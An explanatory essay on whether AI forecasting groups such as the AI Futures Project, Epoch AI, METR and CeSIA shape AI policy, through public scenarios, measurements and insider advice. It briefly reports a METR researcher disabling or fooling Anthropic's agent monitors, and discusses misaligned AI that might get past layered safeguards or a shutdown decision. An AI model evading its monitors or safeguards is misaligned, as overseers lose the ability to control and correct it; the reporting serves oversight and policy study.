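# Can forecasting organisations influence AI policy? The evidence on outside advocacy, insider influence and legal powers

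## What forecasting organisations do and what counts as influence

AI forecasting organisations are research groups, mostly nonprofits, that mainly produce explicit forecasts of how artificial intelligence will develop and what will follow from it. A forecast may be a single probability or a long scenario with dates. The groups hope that publishing these forecasts will lead governments and AI companies to prepare sooner or make different choices. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether that hope is realistic. Some think a good public forecast changes what politicians pay attention to. Sceptics think influence lies with people who hold posts in governments and companies, or with public bodies that have legal powers, such as air crash investigators. Assessing these views requires knowing what the organisations produce, how close they are to the people who make decisions, and what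 would prove that they had changed a decision.

### Three kinds of forecast

A scenario forecast is a dated, detailed story of how events could unfold. The best-known one about AI is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small American nonprofit, released in April 2025. Four researchers wrote the content and the blogger Scott Alexander reworked the prose. They drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises, or role-played simulations, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page. By April 2027 in the story, an American company has built a superhuman programmer and China has stolen a copy. Readers can examine how each event is supposed to cause the next and say which steps they doubt. But each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true, and the writers regard April 2027 as the last point that "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction".

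In trend measurement, researchers measure the same thing repeatedly and extend the line. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks AI agents can finish. Its staff run agents on more than a hundred software tasks, compare the results with the time a human expert needs for each, and estimate the task length at which an agent would succeed half the time. METR calls this length the "50%-time horizon" in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models largely drafted and RAND researchers checked. If that pace held, the horizon would grow from one hour to eight in three doublings, or 21 months. However, extrapolation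 cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau, as Sarma and colleagues point out, and results on software tasks may not carry over to other work.

A judgmental forecast is a probability, given by one person or pooled from several, for a question whose answer will become known. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), reports forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI) that FRI's standing panel gave in April and May 2026. FRI defined AGI as a commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. The median date, assuming that happened, was 2050. Together, the two medians imply about a 40% chance by 2050,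 so they do not show that experts expect AGI by then.

The panel also forecast what METR's 80% time horizon, a stricter version of the same measure, would reach by a much earlier deadline, the end of 2026. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR estimated it at 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Questions like this, unlike the AGI question, let anyone check a forecaster's record within months.

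Officials often need to know whether a particular action would change the probability of an event. Sarma and colleagues observe that decision-makers can learn little about this from a forecast that only gives the event a 20% chance, and they count this among the reasons why forecasts have been underused. They recommend conditional forecasts, which give one estimate if a policy goes ahead and another if it does not. Any of the three methods can produce a conditional forecast, but it is harder to make because the forecaster has to be right about the policy's effects as well as the technology.

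### Five organisations, and what else they do

The AI Futures Project both forecasts and advocates. Its second major publication, *AI 2040*, recommends to US policymakers that the United States and China coordinate a delay of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040 and make all AI research public. The organisation says most of its money comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor.

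Epoch AI keeps databases on chips, data centres and the computing power that companies use to train models. On its *For press* page, the group calls itself "nonadvocacy" and says it takes no specific policy position, but it does sell its expertise. Its 2025 impact report (Epoch AI, 2026) lists commissions from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and consultations with the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office.

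FRI comes closest to doing only forecasting. It surveys its panel every month and publishes the results. METR is mainly an evaluator. It examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

RAND is a large policy research organisation for which forecasting is a sideline. Its crowd-forecasting programme, now closed, collected 200,901 forecasts from 3,433 people, according to the archive of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. RAND researchers still write about forecasting. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026), for example, presents it as a supplement to the methods intelligence analysts already use.

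The first three fit the definition of a forecasting organisation, while METR and RAND make forecasts among other things. The difference matters because an organisation's influence may not come from its forecasts. If a company changes its security because METR broke through it, that is a success for testing but little evidence that forecasts persuade anyone. Likewise, a senator who takes up a proposal from *AI 2040* may have liked the recommendation without reading the forecast.

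### Outsiders, insiders and the people in between

An outsider tries to change an institution's policy without holding a post or any right to make decisions there. An insider holds a post in a government or an AI company, or serves as its trusted adviser. An external evaluator is an independent body that, with an AI company's consent, tests its systems or investigates its incidents.

Real cases range from outside advocacy to insider influence. A group that publishes an open letter and never meets an official is at the outer end. Epoch AI's staff are closer to the inside when they brief congressional staffers, and closer again when Google DeepMind pays them for a report. METR has gone further inside, with one of its researchers spending weeks at Anthropic, with access to internal systems, to test the software that monitors the company's AI agents. The official who drafts the rule and the executive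 who can stop a product launch are at the inner end. People also move between these positions. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, used to do scenario planning at OpenAI.

Access and authority do not always go together. The METR researcher disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitors with modest effort, and could report this but not order a repair. A member of parliament with a vote on an AI bill may never have seen an unreleased model. The evaluator's access also depends on the goodwill of the companies, which provide METR with models and the tokens (in effect, computing time) to run them. METR has resisted this dependence. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) notes that METR's agreements gave the companies no right to approve the industry-level publication. The companies can still refuse to take part in the next one.

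### Where a policy can change

Outside work can influence a policy at four stages: agenda-setting, drafting, adoption and enforcement. Politicians or executives first decide which problems deserve their time. Someone then writes a text, including its definitions, thresholds and exemptions. Adoption is the vote or signature, after which an agency may enforce the policy through inspections and fines. A group can succeed at one stage and fail at the next. For example, a scenario that alarms a whole committee may lead to a bill whose definitions exempt every large developer, and a strict law can go unused because the agency has no staff.

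The targets of influence also differ. A legislature has many members, most of whom know little about AI, and an advocate who fails to persuade one can try another. In an executive, a handful of ministers and advisers may make the decision, often in private. AI companies also make their own policy, mainly through safety frameworks, which are published documents that set out the safeguards required for dangerous capabilities. The same four stages apply to company policy, except that the company usually enforces its own rules.

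### Five grades of evidence

Claims of influence range from "we met the minister" to "the law would not exist without us". Five grades, from weakest to strongest, help to distinguish them.

| Grade | What the record shows | Example | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | A meeting, briefing or exercise took place | Epoch AI briefed members of the US Congress at an Aspen Institute conference in 2025 | Whether it changed anyone's mind |
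| Citation | An official document refers to the work | A Federal Reserve research note of October 2025 mentions Epoch AI | Whether the footnote shaped the argument or decorated it |
| Stated reason | A decision-maker names the work as a reason | Invented: a minister tells parliament that a forecast persuaded her to bring a bill forward | Whether she would have acted anyway |
| Textual trace | Wording from the work reappears in a rule | Invented: a think tank's definition of "serious incident" turns up word for word in a statute | Whether the borrowed words changed what the rule does |
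| Counterfactual effect | A credible comparison with what would have happened without the work | Invented: researchers draw lots to decide which legislators receive a briefing, then compare their votes | Whether the result holds elsewhere |

Some evidence falls between grades. In Epoch AI's survey of its own users, Luke Muehlhauser of the funder Coefficient Giving said that the timelines analysis behind the funder's AI grants often uses numbers from Epoch's reports. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind wrote that the company uses a method from a paper co-authored with Epoch to understand its internal models, and that this supports many decisions. Both statements come close to being stated reasons for a decision, but Epoch AI solicited and selected them, Google DeepMind had commissioned the paper, and neither man described a government decision.

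Plans to inform policy count for less than any of the five. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RAND’s 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024) describes a RAND fellow who was collecting crowd forecasts on China's chip-making tools and expected the results to "help inform proposed policy actions". The overview lists several such projects but no government decision that a forecast changed.

The grades measure how strong the evidence of influence is, not how large the influence was. An adviser who rewrote half a bill by phone may leave no record except a calendar entry. A report may also receive forty official citations without changing anything.

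### How much credit a campaign deserves

Even when a campaign certainly helped, its share of the credit is smaller than intuition suggests. Take a bill with a 20% chance of passing if nobody campaigns for it and a 26% chance if one group does. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Now picture 100 parliaments that differ only by luck. Without the campaign the bill passes in 20 of them, and with it in 26. Assume too that the campaign never does harm, meaning that it never sinks a bill that would otherwise have passed. Then the 26 successes consist of 20 that would have come anyway and 6 that the campaign produced. For someone who knows only that the campaign took place and the bill passed, the chance that the campaign was decisive is

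(26% − 20%) / 26% = 6/26 ≈ 23%.

If the law passes, there is a 23% chance that the campaign made the difference, so the law would probably have passed anyway. The campaign may still be well worth the money, because it raises an important law's chance of passing by six percentage points. A funder deciding beforehand whether to pay for it should consider that six-point increase rather than the 23%.

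Suppose the campaign also did harm, annoying enough members to defeat 2 of the 20 bills that would have passed without it. It must then have caused 8 others to pass for the total to reach 26. The chance that it was decisive in a given success therefore rises to 8/26, about 31%, while the net gain is still six percentage points.

The 20% baseline is the least certain number, because nobody can observe what parliament would have done without the campaign. If the baseline were 24%, the chance that the campaign was decisive would fall to 2/26, or about 8%; if it were 10%, the chance would rise to 16/26, or about 62%. Campaigners and their critics can therefore agree on every public fact about a law and still disagree widely about who deserves the credit.

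Influence is even harder to attribute when a second group worked on the same bill. Suppose the bill needed both a public campaign to reach the agenda and a trusted adviser to settle its wording with the ministry. Each group can then truthfully say that the law would not exist without it, and a funder who adds up their annual reports will count two laws instead of one. If either effort would have been enough, neither was decisive, even though both groups worked hard and saw the bill pass. A group can overstate its influence without lying, because it knows its own meetings in detail but little about the other group's, and a minister may thank both out of politeness.

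AI forecasters are especially hard to separate because they use one another's work. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project told Epoch AI that his team had used Epoch's index of AI capabilities to set a parameter in a forthcoming model, and FRI's panel makes predictions about METR's measurements. An official who acts on one of these forecasts may unknowingly be relying on the work of two or three organisations.

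Confidential work is harder still to assess. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, from public to internally siloed, and the policy covers relationships with AI companies, policy work and funding as well as access to unreleased models. Companies would be unlikely to open their systems to an evaluator who leaked, but secrecy means that outsiders can seldom establish more than that contact took place. Failures also go unreported, including memos that officials ignored and meetings that went badly enough to make later access harder for others. Advisers have a reason to keep quiet about their successes too, because those who claim to have changed a minister's mind may not be invited back, whereas public campaigns need to show donors results. The published record therefore probably understates what insiders do, by an amount that nobody can calculate.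 A memo dated before the decision that later came to light, or an account from the official who received the advice, would be much better evidence of influence than an adviser's private assurance that the advice worked.

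## The case that forecasts can move policy from outside

Most politicians know little about AI, and few parties have a settled position on it. People who expect outside forecasts to change policy therefore think a clear account of what may be coming can still affect what officials worry about and which remedies they consider. Forecasting organisations have four routes to this influence. They can tell a story that many people read, publish measurements that rule-writers use, estimate what a particular decision would change, or prepare a plan for a government to pick up in a crisis. Each route is a theory of change, meaning an account of the steps by which the work should produce an outcome, and does not show whether officials have followed those steps.

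### A story that many people read

Before *AI 2027*, many people had warned that AI might take over, but few had worked out in detail how it would happen. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, says this was the motive for writing it in *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. He also thought that a story would feel more pressing than an abstract argument and that more people would read it to the end.

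Influence should then follow in stages. A large audience reads the story and starts to think that superintelligence could arrive within a few years. Officials can raise the subject without seeming eccentric, because their colleagues and voters have heard of it. A successful scenario therefore widens the Overton window, the range of ideas that a politician can safely voice. Officials consider proposals that once sounded absurd, and some of these may eventually become law.

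The early stages went better than the writers expected. Lifland told AXRP that the attention was at about the 90th percentile of what he had thought possible. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo on the 80,000 Hours podcast, say that millions of people have read the scenario, including US Vice President JD Vance. The writers also hoped to start a debate, but there was less of it. Their contest for rival scenarios drew about 15 entries, mostly of low quality, Kokotajlo told the journalist Jasmine Sun (*forecasts vs. fiction*, 2025). That weakens the route, because the writers meant their story as one of many possible futures, and most readers have seen only that one.

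A story may convince an official that the government should act, but she won't be able to work out from it which cases a rule should cover.

### Measurements that rule-writers use

A law on advanced AI has to define which systems it covers. Dangerous abilities are hard to define in advance, so some rule-writers have used training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Someone drafting a rule like this can use Epoch AI's databases to estimate how many existing models a threshold would catch and which companies make them. They can also extend the trend to estimate how many models it would catch in two years.

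Forecasters can influence policy this way without publicity, and the officials who use their numbers don't have to share their worries about AI. It probably helps that Epoch AI takes no policy positions, because a bill's supporters and opponents can both cite its figures.

However, a measurement can go out of date faster than a law. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. A model that just reaches a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations today could be matched in three years by one that uses an eighth as many, and the law would not cover the new model. Forecasters therefore have to keep measuring, and somebody in government needs the power to change the threshold.

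### Estimates for one decision

Conditional forecasts are most useful when someone has a specific choice to make. The decision-maker names the options and the outcome she cares about, forecasters predict that outcome under each option, and she weighs the difference against the cost. This approach suits FRI, which could put such questions to its panel of experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records).

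In a similar project, the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an advocacy nonprofit, chose about twenty indicators of AI risk and wrote questions about government policies and company agreements that might affect them. Teams of technical experts, policy experts and professional forecasters then gave probabilities. On average, only five or six people answered each question, and Metaculus and FLI warned readers not to treat the results as fully authoritative.

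Even a large and skilled panel can mislead a minister if she asks the question in the obvious way. Imagine 100 possible futures (all the numbers here are invented). AI is dangerous in 50 of them and fairly safe in the other 50. Governments license AI developers in 40 of the dangerous futures but in only 10 of the safe ones, because alarm is what gets such laws passed. Licensing halves the chance of a disaster everywhere, from 20% to 10% in the dangerous futures and from 2% to 1% in the safe ones. The average chance of a disaster in the 50 futures with licensing is

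(40 × 10% + 10 × 1%) / 50 = 8.2%,

and in the 50 futures without it

(10 × 20% + 40 × 2%) / 50 = 5.6%.

If a panel correctly reported both numbers, a law that halves the risk would look harmful. The minister should instead ask the panel to suppose that she decided on licensing by tossing a coin, so that her decision gave no clue about how dangerous AI was. The panel would then put the risk at 5.5% with licensing and 11% without.

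### A plan that is ready before the crisis

The remaining route depends on policy windows, short periods when an event or a change of government makes it possible for a proposal to pass. Forecasters predict what kind of crisis is likely, and someone writes a proposal to suit it. When the crisis comes, officials who have no time to design a policy adopt the one already written. Scott Alexander, who contributed to both of the AI Futures Project's big scenarios, attributes this idea to the economist Milton Friedman in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

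The AI Futures Project took up this approach after *AI 2027*, which was its writers' best guess about what would happen. *AI 2040*, which the project published in July 2026, is "a recommendation, not a prediction". It assumes that the US government follows its advice, but every other actor in the story is meant to pursue its own interests.

They chose a story because they believe that many policies sound sensible only until someone tries to describe how they would work in practice. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), by Joshua Turner and Kokotajlo, describes a test called "scenario scrutiny", in which someone proposing a policy tries to write a plausible scenario where it makes the world better. At each point the writer asks what happens next, and whether anyone in the story could do better by acting differently.

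Some proposals turn out to have no content. A call for "democratic, multinational development" of AGI may come from someone who has no idea which countries would decide what. Others rest on a bad analogy. Governments have retrained workers after earlier waves of automation, but general AI might soon do the new jobs as well. A plan to "beat China" often leaves out what the United States would do with a year's lead, and a plan for a treaty may not account for each country's reasons to cheat. The test can also show that a policy misses the main danger. Turner and Kokotajlo give the example of liability law. In their scenario, a company suspects that its most powerful AI is misaligned, meaning that it has goals its makers did not intend, while a Chinese rival is two months behind. The prospect of a lawsuit would have little effect on whether the company shuts the system down.

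The writers caught one of their own mistakes this way. They wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either built a superhuman programmer, but then realised that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and changed their current policy priorities to match.

Turner and Kokotajlo acknowledge that a policy may pass and still be bad, just as a builder who submits a proper blueprint may not deserve the contract. They also warn that readers get stuck on details, that busy officials need a short list of the main ideas, and that people tend to overestimate the likelihood of events they have imagined vividly.

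### What Plan A would do

In *AI 2040*, superintelligence arrives in 2030 by default. Before then, the candidates in the 2028 presidential election debate five options, which Kokotajlo explained on a Lawfare podcast in August 2026. Plan D is to race at full speed. Plan C is to slow down for safety, using up some of America's lead over China, which Kokotajlo puts at about six months. Plan B adds measures to hold China back, from strict export controls to sabotage or even military strikes. Plan S is to shut down development. *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, a slower build-up under a deal that the United States and China can each verify.

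The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make. They would then track down the existing chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, the writers estimate that the governments could find 98.5% of these, mostly because large data centres are hard to hide. The chips would go to sites open to inspectors from both countries. Some sites would only serve customers, whose conversations would stay private. Slow connections between the chips at these sites would make training a new model there very inefficient. At the research sites, companies would have to publish everything they did. Rodriguez and Cox put the initial cost of the verification hardware at a few billion dollars.

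AI would keep improving, up to a limit that the two countries raised together. In the mid-2030s they would pause development at roughly the level of the best human experts and use AI at that level to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

The deal also has to account for the possibility that it collapses. Kokotajlo estimates that ten times as much compute makes AI research about three times faster, so a hundred times as much would make it about ten times faster. If the deal collapsed after the countries had spent several years building data centres, they would resume the race at a far more dangerous speed. Plan A therefore gives both governments switches that can destroy the new data centres. A cruder alternative is for each country to build its data centres where the other could easily seize them, with the United States building in Mongolia and China building in Canada.

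The writers do not expect governments to adopt all this. Rodriguez and Cox report that they give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance. The blogger Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, cites individual estimates of 3–15% for Plan A and a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be badly weakened within ten years. He objects that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. This is a fair objection to *AI 2040* as a guide to getting a deal adopted. The scenario can still test what would happen after adoption, such as whether China would have reason to comply and how much cheating inspectors would miss.

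Alexander defends the plan as a minimum standard, so that voters can ask whether a politician's own proposal would lead to an equally good outcome. But Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he may have got the early politics wrong. Almost nothing important happens in the story before the deal with China. He now thinks serious domestic regulation should come first, because China would be more likely to join a scheme that America already followed.

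### Leicht's missing link

Anton Leicht's *Powerless Predictions*, written in 2025, the month after *AI 2027* appeared, argues that forecasts could be very useful to AI policy but that the people closest to the forecasters barely use them. Leicht admires *AI 2027* and the work of METR and Epoch AI, and thinks such forecasts have tended to get the direction of events right. Yet safety advocates kept losing political fights, with campaigns that took little account of what the forecasts implied.

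Leicht traces this to a missing step between forecasting and advocacy. Almost nobody turns predictions into a political strategy by working out what opportunity will arise, when, and which allies it will require. Some policy professionals told him that this work goes on in secret. He doubts it, because if so, past campaigns would have looked better informed, and because safety advocates have been willing to discuss other sensitive matters in public.

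He thinks forecasts matter more in AI than in most fields. The technology can make a proposal obsolete before it is finished. Politicians have few fixed views, so a shock can change their positions substantially. At other times, strong economic and geopolitical interests resist regulation. Advocates therefore have to prepare for brief opportunities, and a group that sees slightly further ahead than its rivals has an advantage even if its forecasts are imperfect.

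Leicht gives four examples of poor foresight by advocates in 2023 and 2024. They did not anticipate that AI's growing economic value would change governments' priorities, and the international safety summits foundered in France. They became too closely identified with one side of party politics, and then a new administration repealed President Biden's executive order on AI. They relied on compute thresholds that were becoming less precise, which contributed to the veto of SB 1047, a California bill on large AI models. They also exaggerated how easily people could misuse the next generation of models, and lost credibility when companies built reasonable safeguards.

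Some of the examples support him better than others. Researchers who measured training efficiency could have warned that compute thresholds would become outdated, and anyone who considered the companies' incentives might have expected some protection against misuse. The summits and the executive order depended on politics, which AI forecasters had no special record of predicting. Kokotajlo told Sun that an early draft of *AI 2027* had SB 1047 passing. *AI 2027* also avoided predicting the 2024 presidential election by waiting until it was over. If advocates had consulted the best forecasters in 2023, they would probably have learned that the election could go either way, which was a reason to court both parties.

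That complicates Leicht's remedy, which is that each organisation should bet on one path. A group that expects AI to displace workers before it causes a catastrophe should ally itself with unions, hire people who know labour policy and build a reputation on the subject, so that politicians trust it when the layoffs come. If the group is wrong about the path, it may become almost irrelevant. Leicht accepts this, because other groups will have bet differently.

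An invented example shows when betting on one policy window is better than hedging across all of them. Suppose one of five kinds of window will open and there are five organisations. If each prepares for a different window, one will be ready, and it might have a 50% chance of success. If all five prepare a little for everything and each has an independent 5% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, so betting is better. But if each hedging organisation has a 15% chance, the figure rises to 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%, and hedging is better. Betting also does badly if all five choose the same window, since they will probably all be wrong. Leicht recognises this danger and hopes some coordination will prevent it.

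Governments cannot plan for just one future in this way, because they have to deal with whichever one arrives. *The future of AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, therefore gives policymakers five scenarios with two endings each, from a plateau in AI progress to an intelligence explosion, so that they can look for policies that hold up in most of them. The UK government's own *AI Scenarios 2030*, from its Government Office for Science, leaves out any new action by the British government so that officials can add a policy and see what it would change. An advocacy group that has planned around one scenario will still need a proposal that holds up across several.

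### Who turns forecasts into advice

Organisations differ in whether they take their forecasts to policymakers themselves. Forethought, a small research group, writes for specialists in think tanks, companies and government, and mostly relies on them to reach politicians. These readers can follow a long technical argument, but the forecast reaches a minister only if one of them passes it on. Convergence Analysis, which also builds scenarios, writes policy briefs and approaches governance bodies itself. This avoids relying on an intermediary, but its staff need to know what an official can use.

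The Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting ran a competition to develop that skill. It published five forecasts, on subjects including AI agents, jobs and autonomous weapons, and supplied a four-page template like those officials use to advise political leaders. Entrants had to set out a leader's options in light of a forecast and recommend one. Judges with experience in fields such as energy, national security and AI policy graded the 29 submissions, which included advice on India's exposure to a crash in the AI chip market and on British military doctrine for autonomous weapons.

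The organiser reasoned that an official may have 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation, while most AI safety research only identifies or publicises a problem. Officials must then decide whether to raise the matter, ask for instructions and draft options, and the idea can get lost or distorted each time it passes from one person to another. The organiser reported more success with providing finished advice or draft legislation from the start.

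The competition supplies part of what Leicht found missing by requiring writers to say what a forecast means for one decision. But a four-page memo cannot provide the alliances and reputation that he thinks an organisation needs when an opportunity to influence policy arises. The organiser planned to take the best entries to decision-makers, but did not report that any entry had changed a decision.

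### Could forecasts of a race speed it up?

*AI 2027*, a scenario in which America and China race to build superintelligence, might persuade both to race harder. Kokotajlo told Sun that this worry sometimes keeps him up at night. AI companies could put the scenario in their pitches to investors, or use the threat of a Chinese rival to excuse poor safety work. In a footnote quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, *AI 2027* denies any wish to bring the race about and adds that "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass", but good intentions do not determine what readers will do with the story.

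Kokotajlo replies that the companies already want to go fast and would find another excuse if *AI 2027* did not exist. He also argues that the public can't demand a change of course without knowing where AI is heading, so keeping quiet for fear of encouraging the companies would be self-defeating.

One reply is that the scenario hardly affects behaviour, and the other depends on it doing so. Both can be right if the effect varies with the audience. AI executives had heard about superintelligence for years and had money at stake, whereas most voters and legislators were new to the subject. National security officials are the difficult case, because they may also be new to it and may conclude that America must win. Vance appeared to refer to *AI 2027* when discussing the AI arms race with China, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*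 (2026).

The AI researcher Richard Ngo makes a related criticism of the group's later work. He thinks the work reinforces the race narrative by accepting it, and that the writers should say more firmly that nobody wins a race if the winner loses control of its AI. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Ngo may be right. He and his colleagues talk about the race because policymakers in Washington already do, and they want to offer them a way out.

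Sun also raised the possibility that AI models trained on stories about AI takeovers might learn to behave like the AIs in them. Kokotajlo would remove such stories from the training data, but he still would not trust the resulting system. He argues that if one story could make an AI dangerous, its makers understand it too poorly for it to be safe.

### What a wrong date costs

Putting a year in the title helped *AI 2027* to spread but also gave critics something to use against it. Lifland told AXRP that the name made people focus on the date more than the team had expected, and that some were annoyed to learn that 2027 was not the writers' median. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the writing began, but had moved to 2028 by publication. Late in 2025 he moved it to 2030, which the Irish Examiner reported the following January as an expert having "rolled back his timeline for AI doom".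 By August 2026 he had returned to about 2028.

The forecasters answer that they never claimed to know the year. In June 2025, the AI Futures Project's *What you can do about AI 2027* asked readers to act "with urgency but not certainty". Lifland adds that the median is only the halfway mark of a wide range. After Kokotajlo's median moved to 2030, he still gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Events given a 20% chance should fail to happen four times out of five, so he would not be proved wrong if AGI had not arrived by then.

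That defence works for the probability but less well for the title, which does not mention one. Critics have also found faults in the calculations. Lifland accepts some of the points made by titotal, a pseudonymous blogger who examined the timelines model, and his team changed the model in response. But he rejects the view that such exercises are worthless. Sun takes the dates as a sign of good faith, because they let anyone prove the writers wrong. An official who had risked political standing on the warning might be less forgiving if 2027 passed without AGI, and slower to listen even to forecasters who had never named that year.

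## The case that influence lies inside governments and AI companies

Most of the work that shapes AI policy happens out of public view, a co-founder of CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, argued in 2026. He had campaigned in public before he began advising policymakers privately. About 70% of CeSIA's work now consists of memos and letters that only one policymaker will read, and he guesses that around 90% of policy work inside government administrations is just as hard to see.

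He concludes that people worried about AI put too much effort into research and publicity. He thinks *AI 2027* influenced the debate, but he calls it a strong exception.

### From useful assistant to trusted adviser

Newcomers with a technical background often treat a meeting with an official as their only chance. They arrive with talking points and deliver an urgent warning, regardless of what the official is working on. The co-founder calls this approach "the bazooka". It can work on a parliament, which has hundreds of members. But the three or four people in the executive who may matter for AI policy all know one another, so an organisation can lose access to the whole government after one bad meeting.

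He recommends a slower approach. The adviser finds out what the official is working on that month and helps with it, even if the subject has little to do with catastrophic risk. In a typical note, the adviser might point out that a measure is politically safe because another government document already uses the same language. Weeks or months later, the official calls with a question closer to the adviser's real concern, and by then the two trust each other enough to speak frankly.

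His most concrete example is the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, a list of safety questions that AI companies answer publicly. The G7 countries started the process, and the OECD's secretariat runs the framework. CeSIA worked on the questions and, by his account, made sure they covered whistleblower protection and the thresholds at which a severe risk becomes unreasonable unless the company reduces it. A public campaign would have struggled to do this, because few voters know the questionnaire exists.

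Others could check this claim by looking for an early draft that lacks the questions and a dated CeSIA proposal that contains them, which together would be a textual trace. Without those documents, the evidence is an adviser's account of his own success. Companies answer the questionnaire voluntarily, so a new question may reveal something about their safety practices without changing them.

### Paris and Westminster

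Which officials a group should advise depends on the country's constitution. In Britain, the prime minister comes from parliament, and backbenchers can force the government to act. A group that briefs enough legislators, as the campaign group ControlAI has done, may therefore influence the government, and some of those legislators may later become ministers. In France, voters elect the president directly, and the president appoints a prime minister who is usually not a member of parliament. The EU has also already passed the main law on AI, which leaves less for French legislators to decide.

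The co-founder therefore thinks that CeSIA gains more from briefing the two or three people who matter in the French executive than from trying to persuade the whole parliament. If he had three times the staff, he would gladly assign a third to work with legislators, who can ask questions in committee and give ministers political cover.

He applies the same reasoning to international bodies. The G7, the OECD and the UN Security Council bring governments together, and there is no global parliament. He says the European Parliament was decisive in passing the AI Act, but the Act's effect now depends on the EU's AI Office and on whether a commissioner will fine companies during a geopolitical crisis. The Act does not cover military uses of AI.

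If he is right about how officials get their information, a forecast that goes viral may still not reach the people who make the decisions. Most of the senior officials he works with in continental Europe do not take Twitter seriously as a source. When CeSIA studied its own LinkedIn posts, it found that most of the likes came from people who already shared its concerns, and that only direct messages had reached policymakers. A forecasting organisation that wanted to influence the French government might do better to send one adviser two pages than to reach another million readers.

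### What can go wrong out of sight

CeSIA's co-founder opened his argument with a list of important AI governance decisions that he attributed to insiders. Someone who works on AI policy in France replied that CeSIA probably did not bring about the successes for which it took partial credit. The co-founder answered that CeSIA had played no part in the vast majority of the decisions, and that he had listed them only to show that such insider work exists. One of his colleagues suggested that public pressure may have made officials willing to listen to insiders in the first place. He partly agreed, saying that English-language press coverage had created many of the opportunities but that someone still had to act on them.

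His critic was more worried about quality. When an adviser writes a poor memo, nobody outside the office reads it, so nobody corrects it. With so few officials to advise, one clumsy organisation could ruin all the others' access to them without anyone finding out why. Public forecasters do get corrected. After a blogger found faults in the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, the forecasters changed it. CeSIA takes advice from people with political experience, which may prevent some blunders, but they see only what CeSIA shows them.

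Advisers may also start to flatter the officials they advise. An adviser who could lose access by raising unwelcome subjects has a reason to avoid them, and may end up helping the official justify doing nothing. The co-founder accepts that an adviser must eventually say what he believes, but this leaves the decision about when to speak to the adviser, who has the most to lose by speaking. His critic wants insiders to explain openly what they think and why from the start, so that officials trust them for being right rather than for providing political cover.

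Access can also end after an election, when a new government brings in its own advisers. Legislatures and public opinion change more slowly, but one hostile administration cannot so easily undo an organisation's gains there. International work has a similar weakness. The co-founder concedes that much of CeSIA's strategy will have to wait if the United States refuses to cooperate through the end of 2028. He therefore says that anyone who can get inside the White House should make that the priority.

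CeSIA judges itself partly by how often its recommendations appear in official documents that will change AI policy. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI objects that officials mostly adopt language they already find acceptable, so a high count may mean that officials have influenced CeSIA more than the reverse. CeSIA's co-founder takes this objection seriously, and his examples show how public opinion limits what an insider can propose. Child safety dominates the AI agenda in several countries mostly because voters care about it. CeSIA's poll found that French people favoured "red lines" for AI by nine to one, and CeSIA uses the result to assure political advisers that the idea is safe to support.

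Whether small gains are worth having also depends on a technical question. Insiders usually want to add one more safeguard to those already in place. Suppose there are five safeguards and each fails to stop a dangerous AI system 20% of the time (an invented figure). If they fail independently, the chance that all five fail is

0.2⁵ = 0.032%,

or about 1 in 3,000. But if an AI that is clever enough to get past one can get past them all, the chance is still 20%, and the last four safeguards have achieved nothing. Outsiders who expect the second result see little point in a better questionnaire and ask for a change of course. The co-founder thinks that legal safeguards can fail for different reasons, since a court case may succeed where an audit missed something. He is less sure about the technical safeguards on which the legal ones partly rely.

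### What company staff can change

AI companies make some of their most important decisions, such as when to train a model, how to protect it from theft, and whether to release it, before outsiders know there is anything to decide. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people inside the companies were arguing about whether to release such models or even train new ones. Outside forecasters have to guess at capabilities that these employees can observe.

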